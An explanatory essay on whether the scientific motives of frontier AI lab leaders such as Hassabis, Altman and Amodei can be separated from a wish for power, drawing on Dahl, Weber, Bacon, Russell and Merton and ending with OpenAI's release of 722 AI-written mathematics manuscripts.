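# Can the scientific motives of AI lab leaders be separated from the pursuit of power?

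## Who leads the AI labs, and what do they say drives them?

Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lead, or until recently led, the best-known Western companies that build advanced AI. Each has publicly explained why he does this work, mostly citing scientific curiosity or concern for humanity. The work also gives each of them a large say over a technology that could make whoever controls it very powerful. People who know these men well disagree about how far their stated reasons can be separated from a desire for that power.

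### Labs, AGI and compute

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The word "lab" is a little misleading, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's xAI and the AI division of Meta all do research but are companies or parts of companies, and they depend on products such as the chatbots Gemini (Google), ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic).

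Most of these labs say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The technology journalist Kevin Roose uses a less demanding definition, a system at least as intelligent, honest and reliable as a random stranger, and in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* he says that AI already meets it. Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that AGI was close. Several of the leaders now talk more about superintelligence, by which they mean AI well beyond human ability.

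Compute, the chips and running time used to train and operate AI models, is important because of a scientific claim. In 2017 Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale, so that larger models are smarter. The essay pushed OpenAI towards large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, according to 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese-language summary of Roose's reporting. Amodei's team later quantified the idea as "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as it grows. If this is right, researchers who want to find out what a more intelligent machine can do must first pay for a very large number of chips, so they soon need investors.

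That is one reason why leading a frontier lab brings control over money. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, while Forbes put Altman's personal fortune at $3.1 billion, according to HotNews' *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*. Lab leaders can direct far more money than they own, so indifference to personal wealth, which admirers often cite in their favour, is weak evidence of whether they want control.

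Control over the technology is more direct. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the general public because it judged the model too dangerous to release. The company had also refused to remove ethical restrictions from its agreements with the US defence department, which brought it into conflict with the Trump administration. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and Altman postponed the company's initial public offering until 2027. In each case a few executives decided what the public, an army or the stock market would get, and when, though many people would approve of all these decisions.

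Lab leaders have less control over their staff. Google lost two of its most prominent AI researchers to rivals in June 2026, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to build international tools for slowing AI development. A lab leader depends on a few thousand specialists who can resign, which for now is a real check on the leader's power.

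### The five leaders and their stated aims

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and neuroscientist, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for an estimated $650 million. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, a division of the publicly traded Alphabet, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

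Of the five, Hassabis sounds most like a scientist when he explains his motives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* quotes him telling Mallaby, his biographer, that the true reason to build AI was "to draw closer to what might be called God", meaning whatever intelligence may have designed the world. He also calls improving human health the most important application of AI, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

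DeepMind's old slogan was to solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else. This combines a wish to understand how intelligence works with a wish to use that knowledge on a scale no earlier science has offered. Somebody would have to decide which parts of "everything else" come first and for whose benefit. A machine that could solve everything else would also be the most powerful instrument anyone had ever owned, though Hassabis and his co-founders may have meant only diseases and physics problems. The philosopher John Gray runs into the same difficulty when he tries to clear Hassabis of ambition. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, Gray (2026) writes that Hassabis seems uninterested in accumulating money or power "except as a means" of carrying out his project, but a great deal of money and power could count as a means to a project as large as AGI.

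Altman has led OpenAI since 2019 and was still its chief executive in December 2026. He, Musk and several researchers founded it in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated purpose was to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A non-profit foundation controls the company.

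Altman describes his aims in terms of both discovery and public benefit. At a conference that month he said OpenAI's next models would help people "discover new science", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). In an essay for the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. In September he had warned that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports both the essay and the warning. Altman's own position could bring about the second danger, and he gets some credit for naming it.

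In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer offered a less flattering reading. He told Altman that he saw in OpenAI's early history "an incredibly ambitious young man" positioning himself to build a transformative technology, and asked for "the Sam Altman reason". Altman began his answer with a belief about building AGI that he said he had held since before OpenAI's founding. They could both be right, since someone can sincerely believe that AGI is worth building and also want very much to be the person who builds it.

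Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which he, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded after leaving at the end of 2020. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Amodei talks about danger more than the others do. In September 2026 he published an essay that urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic whether or not other labs did the same. He still expects AI to help humanity in the end, but only "if we build the technology in the right way" (quoted in WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Amodei's case for Anthropic is that a careful lab has to be among the leading ones.

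The rival reading is that Amodei wanted standing. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, he and Brockman fought over control of OpenAI's language-model projects, and Amodei repeatedly felt denied recognition and access, including when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Scientists commonly want to be the ones who make a discovery, so a wish for credit belongs among scientific motives. It differs from a wish for power over others, though it can push a person towards running his own lab.

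Musk left OpenAI in early 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, took over xAI in February 2026. When he launched xAI, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. No other lab has a more purely scientific stated purpose. But *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary and not a strong source, reports that Musk demanded majority control of OpenAI in 2017, during talks about turning it into a for-profit company. Musk says he was the injured party, and he later sued Altman for fraud. According to a Fortune headline, he said in September 2026 that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. Devotion to the work and a need to be in charge of it would explain this about equally well.

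Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, the publicly traded owner of Facebook and Instagram. His shares carry extra votes that give him a majority, so other shareholders cannot remove him. In July 2026 he argued for "personal superintelligence", AI that almost everyone could have, as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. This stated aim has little to do with discovery. Of the five, he states his purpose most openly in terms of power, which he says he wants to spread. Meta makes its money from products that billions of people use, so wide distribution would suit its business whatever he believes.

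### Roose's portraits

Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, is the fullest recent comparison of three of these men. Roose covered technology for The New York Times for many years and spoke to more than 150 people for his reporting on the labs. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the book and Roose's interviews about it by assigning each man a type: Amodei is the survivalist, Altman the seller and Hassabis the scientist.

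Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep it secret, and then pressed the US government to build a bomb before Nazi Germany could. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the bomb's making. Roose told CBS News that the comparison with the bomb is "a genuine and sincere argument" and not a marketing stunt, though he declined to say whether he accepts it. Some support comes from a critic, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. But being sincere about the danger doesn't settle whether Amodei also seeks power. Unlike Szilard, who never controlled the bomb he urged the government to build, Amodei runs the company that builds the technology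 he fears, and by his own argument he should want it to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

Altman comes off worst. In VandeHei's summary, he can sell anyone on anything and has unlimited faith in scaling, and former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, which leaves them unsure what he ultimately wants. VandeHei calls his purpose "the mystery". This is how Altman looks to people who fell out with him; he himself cites human empowerment as his motive.

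VandeHei gives Hassabis the kindest label, but his account complicates it. He reports that Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that developed AI, and to show the public the results only once the big problems were solved. If this account is right, the leader with the most scientific reputation envisioned a small group holding the technology for years before anyone else saw it. Hassabis presumably thought of this as caution. VandeHei also describes him as trying to recapture his "magic and glory", and glory is something scientists want too.

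These portraits are a journalist's, and VandeHei's version is further removed from the people they describe. Roose told potential sources that conversations for the book would be on background and unattributed by default. That was probably the only way to get people in this industry to talk, but it means readers often cannot tell whether a judgement on Altman comes from a neutral colleague or from someone who now works for Amodei.

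### Why the question matters

The leaders have questioned one another's motives for a decade. When Musk asked for control of OpenAI in 2017, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, objected that this would risk an "AGI dictatorship". According to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting, Amodei came to regard Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Brockman as power-hungry and reckless. In 2023 Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Karen Hao's reporting for The Atlantic, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*

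Rivals often judge each other poorly, and Altman has offered a milder explanation for the quarrels. *Sam Altman sheds light on feud with Elon Musk* (Mollman, 2023) reports that, when speaking about Musk in 2023, he said disagreements get more heated the closer people are to wanting the same thing. Whether or not the leaders' judgements of each other were right, they helped drive people out of OpenAI. Amodei left in large part because he did not trust the people running it, and Musk left after its leaders refused him control. Each then built a frontier lab that now competes with OpenAI to reach AGI.

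## What would it mean to separate a scientific motive from a wish for power?

A lab leader can be a scientist at heart and also want power, so critics and defenders can both be right. Musk may have been curious about the nature of the universe when he asked for majority control of OpenAI, and Amodei may have wanted both a safer lab and a lab of his own. Whether the two motives can be separated depends on which scientific motive, which kind of power and which sense of "separate" we mean.

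### Three things a scientist might want

A scientific motive is a wish to find out how something works, to be the one who finds it out, or to see the finding used. Many scientists want all three, but different events would satisfy each wish. Suppose a rival lab built AGI, published everything it knew, and gave the system to hospitals, which used it to cure many people. A leader who wanted to know how intelligence works should be delighted, and so should one who wanted the sick cured, but one who wanted to make the discovery himself would have lost his chance.

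Wanting to know something is different from caring about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a student of literature who wants Joyce's *Ulysses* to keep finding good readers because the novel deserves them, whether or not they benefit from reading it. This devotion isn't altruism, and someone can have it while being completely indifferent to human well-being. The encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the desire that space exploration continue as an example of a desire that is neither self-interested nor aimed at anyone's welfare. Curiosity about intelligence seems to be a desire of the same sort. So if a leader really is motivated by science, that is evidence against greed, but we still learn little about how much he cares what happens to people.

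Wanting to be the discoverer is more competitive. The sociologist Robert Merton studied scientists' quarrels over who found something first, and thought the profession's rules explained them better than vanity did. As *The reward system of science* summarizes his theory, science exists to extend certified knowledge and gives recognition to those who live up to its norms. Only new findings extend knowledge, so most of the recognition goes to whoever gets there first, and even modest people end up fighting for it. Winning doesn't in itself give the winner authority over the loser, but people will use authority to win. As president of the Royal Society, Newton secretly drafted the report in which the society sided with him against Leibniz over who invented calculus.

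Wanting the finding used is the scientific motive closest to a wish for power, because use depends on other people. Someone who wants malaria cured may not mind who cures it, but someone who wants his own system to cure it needs hospitals and governments to adopt that system instead of a rival's. Stich and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider a similar desire, that "I myself be the one" to relieve a friend's suffering, and find it hard to class as either selfish or altruistic.

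### Power to do things and power over people

"Power" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long-running disagreement over whether to define power as an ability to do something or as getting other people to do what you want. Thomas Hobbes took the first view, defining a person's power as his present means to obtain some future good. Max Weber took the second, defining power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. Some philosophers treat power over people as a kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will, while others think the two ideas are too different to combine.

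A lab whose model can design new drugs has the power to do something. If no other lab has such a model, and the lab's chief executive chooses which drug companies may use it, the chief executive also has power over those companies. People who worry about lab leaders' motives mostly worry about power over people, meaning the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, or to stop them from doing what they otherwise would.

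The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), made this idea exact. A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, though they all do as he says, because they would have done it anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they meant to follow does have power. Dahl's measure is therefore a comparison between two probabilities:

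M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that the other person does the thing if you act, and p₂ is the chance that he does it if you don't. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98.

Dahl also wanted to know what the power rests on, how its holder uses it and which responses it can bring about. A lab leader's power might rest on a model nobody else has, he might use it by threatening to withdraw access, and a ministry might respond by dropping a regulation. Dahl found no valid way to put different powers on one scale. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he thought it made no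 sense to ask whether he or the police had more power. It may make just as little sense to ask which lab leader is the most powerful.

Dahl's formula for power does not depend on intent. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead, Dahl would still count this as power, of a negative kind. A lab leader can therefore have a great deal of power over people without ever having wanted it, and wanting it badly doesn't guarantee having much.

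Dahl's examples all involve one person doing something to another, which later writers thought too narrow. One objection was that powerful people can also keep a question from coming up at all. Hassabis's reported plan to show people the results only once the big problems were solved would have given a small group this kind of power, however well it behaved, because the public cannot object to a model it has never heard of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Lukes at first wrote about power mainly as something people exercise, but later defined it as a potential that its holder may never use. By that definition, a leader who has never forced anyone to do anything could still want the power to do so.

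### Means and ends

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something she wants because she thinks it will get her something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of somebody who wants an espresso and comes to want to go to Main Street because she believes a bar there is the best place to get one. Weber applied a similar distinction to politicians in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919. He wrote that they seek power either as a means to other aims, "ideal or egoistic", or for its own sake, because they enjoy the feeling of prestige it gives.

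Instrumental desires depend on beliefs. Someone who wants to go to Main Street only for its espresso bar should lose that desire on learning that the bar has closed. Similarly, a leader who wants to control a lab only because she thinks nobody will otherwise give her enough chips should lose interest in control once somebody does.

She might not, though, because means can turn into ends. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, discussed in the same entry, point out that rewards can give people new desires, including desires for things they then want for their own sake. After ten years of being rewarded for taking charge, someone might well come to like being in charge. A founder's original motive, even if he reports it honestly, may then no longer explain why he runs the lab.

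Most people also act from more than one motive at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism gives the example of a driver who slows down near some children both because she cares about them and because she doesn't want to be prosecuted. Her caution comes from two separate motives, one altruistic and one self-interested. Either motive might be enough to make her slow down without the other, or she might need both, in which case she wouldn't slow down if one were missing.

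Suppose a founder started her lab because she was curious and liked being in charge. If she needed both motives to get through the years of fundraising, a law limiting what she could control would have put her off. If curiosity alone would have been enough, she would have founded the lab even under that law. No such law existed, so people who watched her found the lab couldn't tell whether curiosity alone would have been enough.

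### Four senses of "separate"

Saying that a scientific motive is separate from a wish for power could mean that the two are different concepts, that a person can have one without the other, that they are likely to lead to different actions, or that institutions keep them apart.

They are distinct in concept if we can describe one without mentioning the other, and on the definitions above we can. An astronomer who wants to know how stars form doesn't thereby want anybody to do anything. (Some philosophers object that science is by its nature a pursuit of power, which would make the distinction less clean than it looks.)

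Another question is whether a real person can have one motive without the other. Weber's example of the love of power is the American party boss of his day, who had no political principles and wanted power both as a source of money and for its own sake. Other people struggle with the problem of free will because they think it is deep and important, though a cynic will say that they really want a feeling of mastery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines a similar argument, that every desire works like hunger, in which we want food only for the satisfaction of having eaten. It answers with the example of a parent who sets money aside so that his children will prosper long after his death, when he can no longer feel satisfied. A scientist who starts an experiment that will outlast her is in much the same position. I see no reason here to doubt that pure curiosity exists, but it may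 be rare among people who have chosen to run companies with thousands of employees.

Even when a scientific motive and a wish for power are separate, they may lead to the same acts. A founder who wants only to understand intelligence and one who wants only to command will both probably raise billions, buy chips, hire the best researchers and try to stay ahead of other labs. Their choices differ when science and control conflict, for instance when publishing a result would help other researchers but give up the lab's lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who never does anything unless it is best for himself. He may also be glad to do others good, so each of his acts can have an altruistic motive, yet few people would call him altruistic. A leader who loves research, but never does any that would loosen her hold on the lab, could likewise have a scientific motive for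 everything she does and still put control first.

Institutions can separate jobs without changing anyone's motives. Weber contrasted the civil servant, who carries out orders conscientiously even when she thinks them wrong, with the political leader, who takes a stand and answers for it personally. A civil servant may long to run the country, but she has no authority to do so in her job. Disinterestedness, one of Merton's norms of science, is likewise a rule for a profession rather than a description of how scientists feel. When Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind, Alphabet separated two jobs, at least on paper. We can't infer what either man wants from his new title alone. Conversely, someone with no taste for power may hold a post that gives her sole control of a dangerous technology.

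### Three offers

A counterfactual test asks what a person would choose if she could have knowledge and control separately. Imagine a lab leader who has said for years that she is building AGI in order to understand intelligence. Shortly before her lab succeeds, somebody who always keeps his promises makes her three offers, and she may accept only one:

- Access: she learns everything about how the system works, but has no role in making it and no say over its use.
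- Credit: the history books name her as the discoverer, but other people control what happens to the discovery.
- Control: she runs the lab and decides who gets the technology, but takes no part in the research.

If she chooses access, she wants knowledge more than fame or command, which is good evidence for what she has been saying. It doesn't show that she has no wish for control, because a choice shows only what a person wants most. Turning access down wouldn't show that she wants power either, because plenty of scientists enjoy working things out more than being told the answers.

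Choosing credit would show that recognition matters more to her than deciding how people use AGI. But she might want to make the discovery or only want others to think she made it. To tell which, we could change the offer so that she really does the work. If she accepts only the changed version, she cares about the achievement. Even then, she might expect to turn her fame into influence later, since famous scientists get meetings with heads of government.

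Choosing control would embarrass her, because she would be giving up the research for it, and curiosity could hardly have been her main reason. She might still have chosen it because she enjoys being in charge, wants the technology to reach patients, or fears what somebody else would do with it. To narrow this down, we could promise her that another group will use AGI exactly as she would have. If she wanted control only as a means, she would no longer need it. If she still insisted on it, she would either want control for its own sake or doubt the promise.

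Her choice also depends on who would get what she turns down. If a dictator will control AGI unless she does, almost any decent person would choose control, so we would learn very little from the test. A fair version has to specify who else would control AGI, and that should be someone she has no special reason to fear.

We learn more from the test if we also make the offers one at a time and ask whether she would have spent ten years building the lab for that offer alone. A leader for whom either curiosity or command would have been enough would say yes to access alone and to control alone, while one who needed both would say no each time. Nobody can make these offers to a real lab leader, and whether anything in a real career comes close enough to them is a question about evidence.

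### Hard cases

Some people hate giving orders but also refuse to take them. A lab leader like this wants, in Dahl's terms, other people's power over her to be zero, which needn't involve wanting power over them. Tenured academics have something like this independence. In a company that needs billions from investors, however, the surest way to avoid taking orders is to hold most of the votes. Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta would suit him equally well whether he wanted to command others or only to be left alone. To tell these motives apart, we could offer the leader a small, well-funded laboratory where nobody can interfere with her but where she cannot build frontier models. If she accepts, she probably wanted independence. If she insists on building the most capable systems free of outside rules, she is exercising power over everyone else by deciding what risks they will run, even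 if she takes no pleasure in it.

A leader may also want control only to prevent misuse. Control is then a means to a decent end, but wanting it is still a wish for power over others, because preventing misuse means stopping people from doing what they would otherwise choose. Amodei's case for keeping a careful lab among the leading labs roughly follows this reasoning, as does Hassabis's reported idea that scientists and world leaders should govern the lab that develops AGI. Someone with this motive should be willing to give control to any trustworthy body that would prevent misuse equally well, even if she has no seat on it. She may think, perhaps correctly, that no such body exists. But if she would reject every candidate, however good, her belief that only she is fit for the job will make her behave much like someone who loves power, and she may never notice the resemblance.

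A leader may also want to be remembered, which resembles wanting to be the discoverer. Whether the offer of credit would satisfy her depends on what she wants to be remembered for. Credit should be enough if she wants to be remembered as a great scientist, like Newton, because she needs only people's good opinion and can let others decide what to do with AGI. But if she wants to be remembered as the person who brought humanity safely through AGI's arrival, she also has to be in charge when it happens.

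## Is scientific knowledge itself a form of power?

Some philosophers would say that knowing how a thing works already is, or soon becomes, a way of controlling it, so even an astronomer who only wants to know how stars form misunderstands her own work. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a lab leader wants knowledge or power, since he can't have one without the other. Francis Bacon, C. S. Lewis, Bertrand Russell and Michel Foucault wrote the best-known arguments for this view, though some of them accepted less of it than people suppose.

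### Four arguments

Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and philosopher who drew up a programme for experimental science in the 1620s, usually gets the credit for "knowledge is power". He wrote nearly those words in a 1597 religious essay about God's knowledge. The passage people have in mind is the third aphorism of his *Novum Organum* (1620). In the standard Victorian translation, published in *The Works of Francis Bacon*, human knowledge and human power "meet in one". In the 1902 edition of *Novum Organum* they are "synonymous", which is stronger than his Latin, where they coincide.

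Bacon holds that people can't produce an effect on purpose unless they know its cause. He adds that the cause a thinker identifies becomes the rule a craftsman follows. So whoever learns how nature works also learns how to produce effects in it.

Bacon's premise makes knowledge necessary for power but not sufficient, so it doesn't prove that the two are the same. An astronomer can know why stars explode without being able to make one explode. Bacon recognized this in the previous aphorism, where he writes that neither the bare hand nor the unaided mind can do much, and that people need instruments.

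AI also casts doubt on the premise that people must know the cause of an effect to produce it. Engineers at frontier labs regularly build models with abilities they can't explain, and Amodei admitted in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not understand how their own systems work. A leader who set out to understand intelligence could therefore end up owning very capable systems while understanding little about how they work.

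Bacon wanted power over nature. In his preface, he asks readers to seek knowledge for "the benefit and use of life", and warns them against seeking it for profit, fame, power or superiority to others. Later in *Novum Organum*, he ranks the desire for power within one's own country lowest, the desire for power for one's country higher, and the desire to extend the human race's power over the universe highest. He would therefore have distinguished lab leaders who seek power over nature for human benefit from those who seek power over other people, and preferred the former.

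In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over other people, with nature as the tool. His examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. In peacetime anyone who can pay may use them, but the people who make them, sell them or permit their sale can refuse. Governments can also use aeroplanes to bomb people and the wireless to spread propaganda. And a generation that uses contraceptives for selective breeding decides what later generations will be like, without their consent.

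Lewis's argument didn't depend on the owners being wicked, since he thought that even under public ownership a majority would have the power over a minority, or a government over its citizens. In the extreme case, he imagined a few planners who could shape the minds of everyone born after them. They might at first see themselves as humanity's servants, but because they would also decide what people counted as good, Lewis thought they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

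All three of Lewis's examples are products. An airline can refuse to sell you a ticket, but it can't stop you from learning why wings produce lift. Lewis shows that products give some people power over others, but not that scientific findings do.

In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), Bertrand Russell argues that the wish for power has gradually taken over from love of the world as the motive for science. The Marginalian's *Bertrand Russell on the Two Types of Knowledge* (2017) quotes much of the last chapter, in which he writes that we seek knowledge of a thing "because we love the object or because we wish to have power over it". He thought the early Greek philosophers loved the world and wanted to understand it. But in his view, science turned out to be bad at revealing what reality is ultimately like and extremely good at changing it, so the rewards went to people who wanted control.

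This claim about history presupposes that the two motives differ. The philosopher David Papineau makes a similar point in his introduction to a later edition (*Preface*), noting that Russell distinguished sharply between science as insight and science as technique. Russell did not object to all power, but saw danger in "power wielded for the sake of power".

Russell also imagined a state run by scientific experts, who hide much of what they know from everyone except a "priestly class of researchers" chosen for brains and loyalty. The rulers sincerely believe that mankind depends on them and that they have a duty to serve it. Their secrecy still ruins science, because young researchers learn to hide ideas that would upset their elders. This is satire, not evidence about real laboratories, but Russell saw that people can sincerely feel a duty to others while monopolizing knowledge.

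Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, went furthest, arguing in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that power over people produces knowledge about them, that this knowledge produces more power, and that neither exists without the other. He studied prisons, schools, hospitals and barracks, where staff could learn about inmates and pupils because they had the authority to watch, examine and keep files on them. What they learned gave them new ways to classify and correct people. In a school examination, for instance, a teacher finds out what the pupils know and ranks them in the same act.

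Foucault told interviewers that the political connections of physics or chemistry were far harder to trace than those of psychiatry. He also said he laughed when people credited him with the thesis that knowledge is power, because if the two were identical he would have had no relation between them to study. This leaves room for an astronomer to seek knowledge without seeking power. Foucault's argument about knowledge and power applies much better to chatbots than to astronomy. A company that runs a chatbot can record what millions of people ask and see how different answers influence them. It can then use what it learns to change the answers and influence people more effectively.

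### What sharing changes

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientists' own norms stop a discoverer from using a finding to gain control. In a 1942 essay, he listed four: scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, share what they find, keep personal interest out of their results, and scrutinise everything. He called the second norm "communism", meaning common ownership. Under it, a discoverer gets recognition but doesn't otherwise own the discovery, and keeping it secret violates the norm.

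Scientists don't always follow Merton's norm that scientific findings should be common property. When Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 researchers who studied the Apollo moon rocks, he found that many of them defended secrecy, partly because it kept rivals from stealing their ideas. Merton himself saw that the norm conflicts with treating technology as private property. Frontier labs can't avoid this conflict, because the model is both their main finding and the product they sell.

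The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that science works because nobody runs it. He compared scientists to people doing a jigsaw puzzle together, who make the fastest progress when they work in sight of one another, so that each time someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next one. Scientists likewise choose their own problems and adjust to what others publish, so his argument holds only if they can all see one another's results. Senior scientists do influence who gets jobs and whose papers appear, but Polanyi thought that scientists hold this authority over one another and that nobody holds it over all of them.

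Another reply doesn't depend on how scientists behave. Once everyone has a piece of knowledge, its discoverer can't get anyone to do anything by threatening to withhold it. Newton, for example, has no power over people who use calculus. Dahl measures power by comparing what people do with and without someone's intervention, and by that measure a discoverer who has told everyone has almost none left.

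Sharing a discovery takes power away from the finder, but other people may gain some. After physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, anyone could read how it worked, but only a government able to produce bomb material on an industrial scale could build a weapon. Publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus would give power to every reader with a suitable laboratory.

Even in mathematics, the power that knowledge gives depends a lot on who else has it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had used Claude to discover weaknesses in cryptography and had spent $100,000 on the work, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). The only person who knows about a serious weakness of this kind might be able to read other people's secrets. Once the weakness is public, engineers can replace the faulty method, and that person loses the advantage even though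 the mathematics hasn't changed.

### A finding that is also an instrument

In most sciences it is easy to tell a finding from an instrument. Galileo found Jupiter's moons with a telescope, and other people could build telescopes and look for themselves. When a lab trains a frontier model, it gets both at once. It learns what a network of a given size, trained in a given way, can do, and it has the weights, the file of numbers needed to run that model. The lab can publish the test scores and keep the weights. Outsiders then know what is possible but can't do it, and very few of them could afford to train a model of their own.

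DeepMind chose to share AlphaFold 2, the version that made its protein system famous. In July 2021 it published the method and the code, and together with the European Bioinformatics Institute it opened a free database of predicted protein structures, which held more than 200 million a year later. A biologist at a poor university or a rival drug company can download a structure without asking anyone, and DeepMind can't take it back. The work also won Hassabis his Nobel Prize, so this is very close to Merton's bargain, in which scientists give their discoveries to everyone in exchange for recognition.

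DeepMind shared less of the next version, AlphaFold 3. When it and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published the system in *Nature* in May 2024, they released no code. Outside scientists could use a website that limited daily predictions and forbade commercial use, while Isomorphic used the system to design drugs. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights, still only for non-commercial work.

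Hassabis ran DeepMind on both occasions, so a change in his love of science probably doesn't explain why the company gave away much less the second time. The new version could predict how proteins bind to possible drugs, which made exclusive use of it much more valuable to a drug company.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant under an open licence. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime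 numbers. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

If the theorems are right, they now belong to everybody, and OpenAI has little power over the people who use them. OpenAI acknowledges that some may be wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the company's new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them, which fits better with OpenAI's warning.

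OpenAI has not released the model, its name or the prompts. Others can still check the proofs, but checking how the model found them is much harder. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Engadget, advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. OpenAI says it is working towards a responsible release, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but has given no date.

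Some mathematicians were angry that OpenAI released over 700 files at once. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power rather than scholarship and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the group's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. OpenAI says it wants to extend the frontiers of knowledge and make new discoveries possible.

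OpenAI's release was both a gift and a display of power, because OpenAI alone chose the problems, the results and the date. In September it had announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without saying which. For about a month, a doctoral student working on a well-known problem couldn't tell whether OpenAI already had the answer. OpenAI could have changed her plans with one sentence, which is power over another person in Dahl's sense. Polanyi's puzzlers would have had a similar grievance if one of them had taken the puzzle into another room and come back with 722 pieces fitted. Publishing ended OpenAI's power over people working on the released problems, but it still has that power over people working on whatever the model solves next.

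OpenAI also decided how much advice to follow. It consulted the advisory group on how to publish and disclosed how many problems it had tried, a number Willison had complained was missing from its August announcement of ten results. But it rejected the group's suggestions to publish the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

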